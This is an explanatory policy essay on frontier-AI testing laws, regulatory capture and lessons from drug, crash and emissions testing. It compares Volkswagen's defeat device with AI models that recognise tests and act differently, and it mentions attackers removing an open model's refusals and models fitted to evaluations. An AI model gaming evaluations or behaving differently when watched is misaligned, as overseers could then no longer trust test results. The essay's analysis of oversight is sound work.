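A laboratory trial of a startup's model needs about as many participants as a trial of a large company's, so testing takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. A hypothetical $2 million testing program would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 20 percent to the cost of a $10 million one. Requiring the same tests for both projects could keep the smaller developer out of the market.

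Testing costs aren't entirely fixed, though. A weak model may fail the quick, cheap knowledge tests so badly that evaluators have no reason to run a trial. Small firms tend to build weaker models, so they could often stop early.

The existing laws mostly exempt small firms, based on the computation that went into a model and the developer's revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out these criteria for the three states.

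| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumed "systemic risk") | No minimum |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's definition also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, a condition that Latham & Watkins' comparison omits. All three states count affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large company is not exempt.

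A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has light duties. In California, it must report critical safety incidents and publish a short notice for each new model, with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or test results. For the smallest company above both thresholds, the testing program priced above would cost about 1 percent of revenue.

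The compute threshold alone exempts most startups. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that and an hour of chip time costs $2, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million. The hypothetical $10 million project would fall below even the European threshold of 10²⁵.

That protection will weaken as computation gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Cheaper computation doesn't weaken the revenue threshold in this way, so small developers in the American states will increasingly rely on that threshold for protection.

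### What remains of the entry-barrier argument

The exemptions in the American laws answer most of the argument as it applies to the heavier duties, because startups that don't have to write a safety framework can't be priced out by the cost of one. Illinois also charges large developers proportionally for the cost of administering its law, so incumbents pay for a system that leaves smaller competitors mostly alone.

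The argument is stronger in Europe. At the prices above, a $2 million testing program would add about 14 percent to the cost of a training run just over the EU's compute threshold, and a company with no revenue would still have to evaluate the model. The EU does not prescribe a $2 million program, and its code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, so the actual burden may be much lower. But a compute threshold alone distinguishes startups from established developers less reliably than revenue does.

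Legislators can also change the thresholds. An earlier version of California's bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A $5 million program would cost a company at that threshold 5 percent of its revenue. The final law requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

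Voluntary standards could affect small firms without any change in the law. California's SB 813, which sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations, makes an audit under its standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. A company that can't afford an audit would go to court without that evidence. Large customers might also start asking every supplier for one. The Chamber of Commerce raised this possibility by asking whether the bill's standards would be advisory or would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

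In that case, a shortage of auditors would make things worse. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to sharply limit the pool of auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The firm advises large developers to start looking now. Smaller companies that wanted an audit later could find the best auditors busy.

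TechNet, a technology trade group, similarly complains that differing state rules may make a company pay the fixed cost of compliance several times. This is a reasonable worry about future laws but a weak objection to the current ones in California, New York and Illinois. The law firm Latham & Watkins, whose clients have to comply, says that programs built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit.

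The revenue exemption also weakens safety oversight. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train one of the world's most capable models without having to give any of the three states a summary of its risk assessments. Legislators could close that gap by counting investment as well as revenue, but this would restore some of the burden on new firms that the exemption removed.

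### Developers of open-weight models

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them or stop other people from training away the model's refusals. A careful evaluator therefore has to test what the model could do after an attacker modifies it, which takes more work than testing the model as released.

Missing a dangerous ability is also more serious in an open model. Suppose a company discovers one a month after release. It can restrict a closed model at once, ending the public's exposure after one month, but if the model is open and people keep using it for two years, the exposure lasts 24 times as long. That is a good reason to test open models more thoroughly, but it means a developer that gives its model away may face higher testing costs than one that sells access.

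Limits on release are a larger burden than the financial cost of compliance. If a rule requires safeguards before a model with a certain capability can be released, a closed developer can add a filter. An open developer may have to keep the weights private, because users can remove any filter it adds. An exemption for small firms doesn't help a large open developer, and its closed competitors would benefit from the restriction. The rule treats the two differently because their releases carry different risks, so the difference isn't by itself evidence of favoritism, though someone suspicious of the closed developers' motives could call it an entry barrier.

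The state laws don't go that far, because no test result bars a release under them. California's law covers publishing weights, since it defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A large developer of an open model must therefore publish summaries of its risk assessments like any other large developer. The EU excuses open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

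SB 53 ignores risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model the law regulates. This limit could matter a good deal to open developers, because they can't rely on the exception by showing that someone else's open model already gives the same answers. Comparisons with earlier open models, like those in Meta's report on its coding model, would still be useful evidence about added risk.

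California's law mostly doesn't cover people who modify an open model. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the 10²⁶ threshold, and a small company that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a published model hasn't done so. This keeps the cost of building on open models low, which answers part of the entry-barrier argument, but it also means nobody has to test the modified version that people use.

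### The theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping competitors out. The few firms that gain have good reason to lobby, while the losses are spread among customers and would-be entrants and may be too small or uncertain for any of them to fight over.

If a testing law cost every AI developer $5 million and drove out a startup that would have taken $50 million of a large developer's profits, the large developer would gain by supporting it. It could truthfully say that the law improved safety and still want it to protect its profits.

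But a company can offer the same support without wanting such an advantage. For example, testing might cost each of two developers $5 million, and a developer that tests while the other releases immediately might lose another $20 million in sales. Each might be willing to pay $5 million for better safety but not $25 million, so neither tests. If a law makes both of them test, each pays $5 million and neither loses sales to the other. Both developers would benefit from the law, and the public might too.

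A company's support is therefore weak evidence of capture, because both explanations predict it. Stronger evidence would be a company fighting exemptions for small rivals, seeking legal protection that only large firms could afford, or lobbying to weaken its own duties while keeping those of other companies.

### Who supported the laws and who fought them

David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, which the company had endorsed, was written to exempt firms with less than $500 million in revenue. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a broader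 charge in 2023, arguing that some executives warning about AI wanted a government-protected cartel.

Amodei's reply is persuasive about SB 53, which burdens startups too little to be likely to eliminate them. But it doesn't settle what Anthropic wants from other laws, and by June 2026 Amodei was asking for much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his proposal that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. A government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. The entry-barrier argument would fully apply to such a law if it had no revenue exemption.

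Anthropic also proposed rules that would constrain Anthropic itself. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of a developer's risk report and could publish criticism of it without disclosing confidential details. The government could arrange pooled funding so that evaluators didn't depend on any one company. A developer that only wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to propose these measures.

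*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this kind of standard lets developers set the agenda for evaluators and leaves out the most common harms. This is a plausible form of regulatory capture, though it narrows the law rather than keeping firms out of the market.

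Companies have influenced the details of the state bills as well as endorsed the results. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, and OpenAI did the same hours before Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

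The most suspicious provision in SB 813 was removed before the bill passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) summarized an early version as offering developers civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) is more exact, saying that a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A company that could afford certification would have bought protection that a poorer rival lacked. The final law, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

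AI companies still have some ways to influence verification. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organization take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment is at market rates and does not depend on the result. Credit rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. SB 813 also requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but including them gives their companies a chance to influence the standards that verifiers will apply to them.

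Policy advisers change jobs much as evaluators do. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that defends California's approach, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives incident reports, and that an adviser now works at OpenAI. A state may therefore struggle to find expert advisers with no ties to the industry.

Many of the industry's lobbyists opposed these laws, which suggests that the laws do not simply benefit the industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while TechNet and two other business associations wanted it amended. TechNet also opposed SB 813. In August 2025, Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict AI rules. It later targeted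 Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

The opponents of SB 53 had at least as much visible influence as its supporters. To meet their concerns, California's legislators removed the bill's independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher threshold helped smaller companies, but the other two changes helped the largest ones, and critics who look for capture only among a law's supporters would miss the opponents' influence.

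### Laws too weak to burden anyone

The changes to SB 53 support the opposite complaint, that testing laws require too little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch". The Hill notes that its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for potential harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI cautiously welcomed the milder law as a step toward federal rules, "if implemented correctly".

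SB 813 requires even less of developers. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework.

Penalties can be lower than the cost of serious testing. In Illinois, a company that promised a $1.9 million laboratory trial in its framework and then skipped it would face a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of that revenue. Bad publicity might deter the company more, but only if someone discovered that it had skipped the trial.

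The critiques that a law burdens nobody and that it keeps small firms out of the market can't both be true of the same law. A law could be trivial for large companies and ruinous for small ones, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, but the revenue exemptions make this implausible for the three state laws. The critique that SB 53 and SB 813 are too weak is much better supported than the critique that they keep small firms out. A law like the one Amodei proposed could be strict enough to raise real concerns about market entry.

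A weak law can benefit large developers if it gives them a reputation for being regulated or takes the place of a stronger law. This version of the regulatory capture argument fits California's 2026 bills better than the claim of a conspiracy against startups, because the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both endorsed a system that neither has to use. The argument would be more convincing if the companies had then cited those laws as a reason to reject binding ones. But Anthropic had already called for mandatory testing before it endorsed the bills, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on the day Newsom signed them.

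## What drug, vehicle and emissions testing teach

People who want stricter AI rules often compare AI with older, more heavily regulated industries. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that in other high-stakes industries "we don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks", citing drug trials as its example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

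But companies in the older industries do much of their own testing. A drug company designs, pays for and runs most of its trials, and an American carmaker certifies its own cars as safe. The larger difference from AI is what outsiders can do with the results.

| | Drugs (US) | Vehicle safety | Vehicle emissions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Crash protection, brakes, lights and so on | Pollutants per mile or kilometer | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, some behavior |
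| Tester | Manufacturer, with government review of the data | US: manufacturer. Europe: approved laboratory | Mostly manufacturer, with government rechecks | Mostly developer, with outsiders by invitation |
| Before or after sale | Both | US: government checks after sale. Europe: both | Both | Mostly before release |
| Burden of proof | Manufacturer | US: government, to show a violation. Europe: manufacturer | Manufacturer | Mostly the public; under the EU code, developers apply their own criteria |
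| Result of a failure | No approval; later, a warning, limits or withdrawal | Recall; in Europe, also refusal of approval | No certificate, recall, fines | Mostly what the developer's own policy prescribes |
| Later monitoring | Reports of side effects, further studies | Complaints, defect reports, crash statistics | Tests of cars in use | Some incident reports; developers' private records |

### How drug makers came to bear the burden of proof

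Under the first American drug law, passed in 1906, a company could sell a medicine without submitting any evidence. To remove a product, the government had to show that its label was false. After a 1912 amendment on false cures, it also had to prove that the seller intended to defraud people. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how a former shirt salesman sold horsetail extract as a diabetes treatment. The government took him to court and produced death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract, but the jury ruled in his favor.

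In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing the solvent, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, many of them children. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938 and required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

A weakness of the new law was that a drug gained approval automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act in time. In September 1960, a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in some two dozen countries. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, she and two colleagues had 60 days to object.

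Accounts differ on who bore the burden of proof. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe, while FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says that manufacturers had to provide evidence of safety. FDA's account describes the law better, but Scientific American's captures how the deadline worked, because the drug would have been approved if an official had done nothing. Despite constant pressure from the company, Kelsey kept rejecting its evidence as inadequate.

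About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, which had about three times as many people. The drug never went on sale in the United States, and the American cases occurred because its distributor had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials. In response, a 1962 law tightened control over trials and required patients' informed consent. It also required proof that a drug worked and ended automatic approval.

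Kelsey blocked thalidomide without any test showing that it caused birth defects, because the company had not shown that it was safe. This case is the strongest historical support for making developers prove safety when test results are unclear. It is weaker support for evaluation-based governance as companies practice it, since most of their policies call for a response only when a test finds a danger or comes close to finding one.

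Defenders of today's weak AI laws can also draw on this history. Congress acted after disasters, but in both cases legislators had been working on the problem for years. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the poor evidence that drugs worked before thalidomide gave Congress a reason to act. FDA's *Part III* says the disaster was "narrowly averted" in the United States. A country that waits for an AI disaster before strengthening its laws may not be as lucky.

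### Trial phases and what they miss

A drug company must submit animal data and a study plan before it tests a drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to review them and can stop the trial if it would put volunteers at unreasonable risk. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the trial phases that follow.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safe dose and early side effects | About 70% |
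| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Effectiveness and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Benefit, and most of the safety data | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Further safety monitoring | — |

Multiplying the three rates suggests only about 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, so the tests don't account for every failure. But drug companies expect most of their candidates to fail, whereas AI developers generally expect to release a flagship model once they have trained it.

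Even a Phase 3 trial includes far fewer people than may eventually take the drug. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. The same calculation applies to a model that fails every attempt. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a drug with 10 million users would harm 10,000 of them. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of side effects after approval. If it learns of a serious new risk, it usually adds a warning to the label. It sometimes limits who may take the drug, and in rare cases the drug comes off the market.

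### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how approval and later monitoring can both fail. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In June 2000, the agency received the results of a trial in which 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that people at first attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

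The label for Vioxx didn't carry a warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* says that scientists urged the FDA to request more safety trials, but that it asked only for precautions on the label. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found an increased risk. This was more than four years after a trial had first pointed to the danger. Merck could choose an innocent explanation for the early result, as AI developers can when their results are ambiguous, and the FDA did not make it test that explanation promptly.

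Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. It applies the later trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to over 80 million users. The result is probably too high, because many people took rofecoxib only briefly, and the paper's own data showed no clear increase in risk during the first three months of use. David Graham, an official in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee in 2004 that the drug had caused heart attacks and strokes in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans.

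Doctors who report suspected side effects are unlikely to notice extra heart attacks, since older patients often have heart attacks anyway. Moslemzadeh and colleagues therefore used British medical records to identify 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each person's use of the drug just before the event with the same person's use months earlier. This method could detect a raised risk from records covering the first two years of sales, about three years before Merck withdrew the drug. A second method, which compared patients to similar people, needed three years of records.

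The researchers had the advantage of knowing which drug and which harm to look for. Still, doctors had already recorded the evidence, and nobody needed Merck's permission to analyze it. The closest equivalent for AI is the records companies hold of how people use their models, which outsiders can rarely examine.

### Two ways to approve a car

Since the late 1960s, American carmakers have themselves certified that each car they make meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve a model before sale. It buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect.

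In Europe, a manufacturer needs "type approval" before it can sell a car model. A laboratory tests a sample car or watches the manufacturer test it, and a national authority approves the model for sale throughout the EU. The authority must also check that the cars leaving the factory match the sample. This gives the government a chance to stop an unsafe model before it goes on sale, but it doesn't guarantee that the laboratories and authorities are independent. Manufacturers paid the laboratories and could choose which country's authority to use, so both had a reason to be lenient.

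Comparing road deaths would not show which system works better, because Americans and Europeans drive different distances, at different speeds, and in different kinds of cars. Both systems depend on clear standards. An American carmaker can declare that a car meets the braking standard because the standard defines the test and the passing result. The state AI laws also rely on self-certification, but they let developers choose the test and the threshold.

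### The small-overlap crash test

American insurers have done their own crash tests for decades through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which publishes ratings but has no power to ban a car. In its main frontal test, 40 percent of the car's front hit a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By the late 2000s nearly every new car earned the top rating, "good".

People were still dying in frontal crashes in those cars. The institute studied these crashes and found that many involved only the outer edge of the front, as when a car clips a tree or pole. In 2012 it introduced a test, run at the same speed, in which just 25 percent of the car's front hits a rigid barrier. The barrier misses most of the structure that carmakers had strengthened to absorb a crash.

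Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated "good", one "acceptable", four "marginal" and four "poor". Carmakers then redesigned their cars, and ratings improved quickly, but the test covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned "good" on the driver's side, and only one earned the same rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened the driver's side and left the passenger side unchanged. The institute began rating the passenger side the following year.

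This is a clear physical example of Goodhart's law, but the old test was still useful. The institute estimated that drivers of cars rated "good" on it were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Designing for the test had improved safety in crashes like the test more than in other crashes.

The insurers could find the gap because they compared their ratings with deaths on the road. Evaluators of bioweapons capability have no comparable record of deaths. For hacking or fraud, evaluators could compare test scores with real attacks, which would at least show whether higher-scoring models cause more damage. The insurers were also more independent than most AI evaluators, since they could buy any car without asking the manufacturer. They also lost money when people were hurt, which gave them a reason to find unsafe cars.

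### How Volkswagen cheated

American emissions rules are stricter than the safety rules because a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The carmaker does most of the testing itself, on rollers in a laboratory, and the EPA repeats some of the tests.

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars that were cheap to run and met the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Fully controlling these gases used more fuel or more of a urea solution that drivers had to refill, so Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. It used information such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully when the pattern matched a test and reduced them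 at other times.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean on the road. It expected to find that cars built for the tougher American limits were. In 2013 it hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them in California. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, almost 4,000 kilometers on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

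| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Mostly at or below the limit |

On the road, the Jetta emitted about 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometer, against a limit of 0.043. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the California air regulator's laboratory, so the cars were not simply broken. The BMW showed that a diesel car could stay near the limit on the road.

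The researchers published their results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers. California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. That December it began recalling about 500,000 cars to update their software. California tested the repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On September 3, the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests.

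The EPA announced the case on September 18 and initially counted about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016 it agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in a settlement covering roughly 475,000 American cars, or about $31,000 per car. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

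The EPA told carmakers within a week of the announcement that it would add tests under conditions they might not expect. In September 2017, the EU began requiring road tests of new models, using portable equipment. It had planned these tests before the scandal because its scientists had found in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. At first, the rules let a car emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. A 2018 law required national authorities to check cars already on sale, and let the European Commission order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. By comparison, the maximum fine under Illinois's AI law is $3 million for a repeat violation.

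### What oversight bodies can do that AI evaluators can't

The Belfer Center study that found little public evidence of companies acting on outside evaluations also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could lead AI companies to respond more consistently to the risks evaluators find.

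Volkswagen's case shows why all of these matter. The researchers had access because they could obtain ordinary cars. Volkswagen had to respond to the regulators because it needed their certificates. Its remediation, the 2014 recall, didn't work, which the regulators learned only because California verified the repair. They kept following up until the company confessed. If they had closed the case when Volkswagen announced its recall, the cheating might have continued for years.

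AI evaluators are more like the university researchers than the EPA, because they can publish a finding but can't make a company answer it. In some ways, their access is also worse than the researchers' was. Anyone can buy a Jetta and take it apart, but a customer of a closed AI model can't inspect its weights or switch off its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that most third-party AI evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems, whereas on-site evaluations are common in nuclear power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* adds that developers largely control the interpretation of the results.

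The comparison suggests that better tests alone won't be enough, because the university's test was good and Volkswagen still deflected questions about it for more than a year. It doesn't prove that the same mechanisms would work for AI, since Merck and Volkswagen both sold harmful products for years under established regulators.

### Where the analogy fails

A pill on sale contains the same drug at the same dose as the pill tested in the trial, and the FDA approves it for a stated use. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the regulator can still weigh its benefits and harms for a particular illness. A general-purpose model has no such specific use to assess. Its developer can also retrain it after testing, and customers can give it new tools. Better tools alone greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking test.

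Drug companies must ask for approval of major changes to their products, and recent European rules require carmakers to check whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that would give an American official 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" change to a model. Those criteria would need to cover tools and computing power as well as changes to the weights, or they would miss improvements like the one in the hacking test. People other than the developer would make many of the changes to an open-weight model.

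Drug trials are also slow compared with AI progress. If capability doubles every four months, as Anthropic has estimated, it would double 12 times during a four-year trial. A government could still require such a trial, but it would be choosing to slow AI down and should defend the rule on those grounds.

Crash testers can repeat a failure, since if one car's structure collapses at 40 miles per hour, another car of the same model will almost certainly do the same. An AI model, by contrast, may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and may act differently if it recognizes the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting.

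Volkswagen's cars detected when they were undergoing emissions tests, which makes the case the closest parallel to evaluation awareness in AI models. But engineers had written the software that did this, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could identify people responsible. A model could learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet reliably detect this from its weights.

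Road testing also solves less of the problem for AI. The Volkswagens polluted on ordinary trips, so a few drives were enough to expose them. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, an evaluator who examined 1,000 real sessions would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance. Even a sample that large would show only what the model tends to do for ordinary users, so the evaluator still would not know what it could do for a skilled attacker.

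### Lessons that carry over

The lesson from thalidomide about deadlines applies to AI with little change. If the government has a month to examine a model and the developer may release it when the month ends, overworked officials can approve a dangerous model by doing nothing. A binding law could instead require explicit approval, as Congress did for drugs in 1962. This would protect the public when reviews run late, but it would also delay harmless models. Congress addressed such delays for drugs in 1992 by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA committed to deadlines for its own work.

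The crash tests are a reason to vary a test's conditions even when the original test is good. Evaluators can't easily make a model forget a test, but they can change the tools, the task and the apparent user, and check whether the score changes. A large drop after a small change would suggest that the developer had fitted the model to the test. For dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score, evaluators should worry more about a large rise.

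Regulators can also test developers' fixes, as California did with Volkswagen's repair. The US government tested Claude Fable 5's new safeguard, and it could do the same after other serious findings. This doesn't require a perfect measure of danger, because the evaluator only has to check whether a known fault is still there.

The lesson from Vioxx applies only to harms that happen often. Outside researchers with access to usage records, under strict privacy rules, might find that a model is helping many fraudsters long before anyone reports it. They couldn't use the same method to prevent a pandemic, because the first case in the records might be the one that starts it. For that kind of harm, a regulator would have to do as Kelsey did and refuse approval when the evidence of safety is inadequate.
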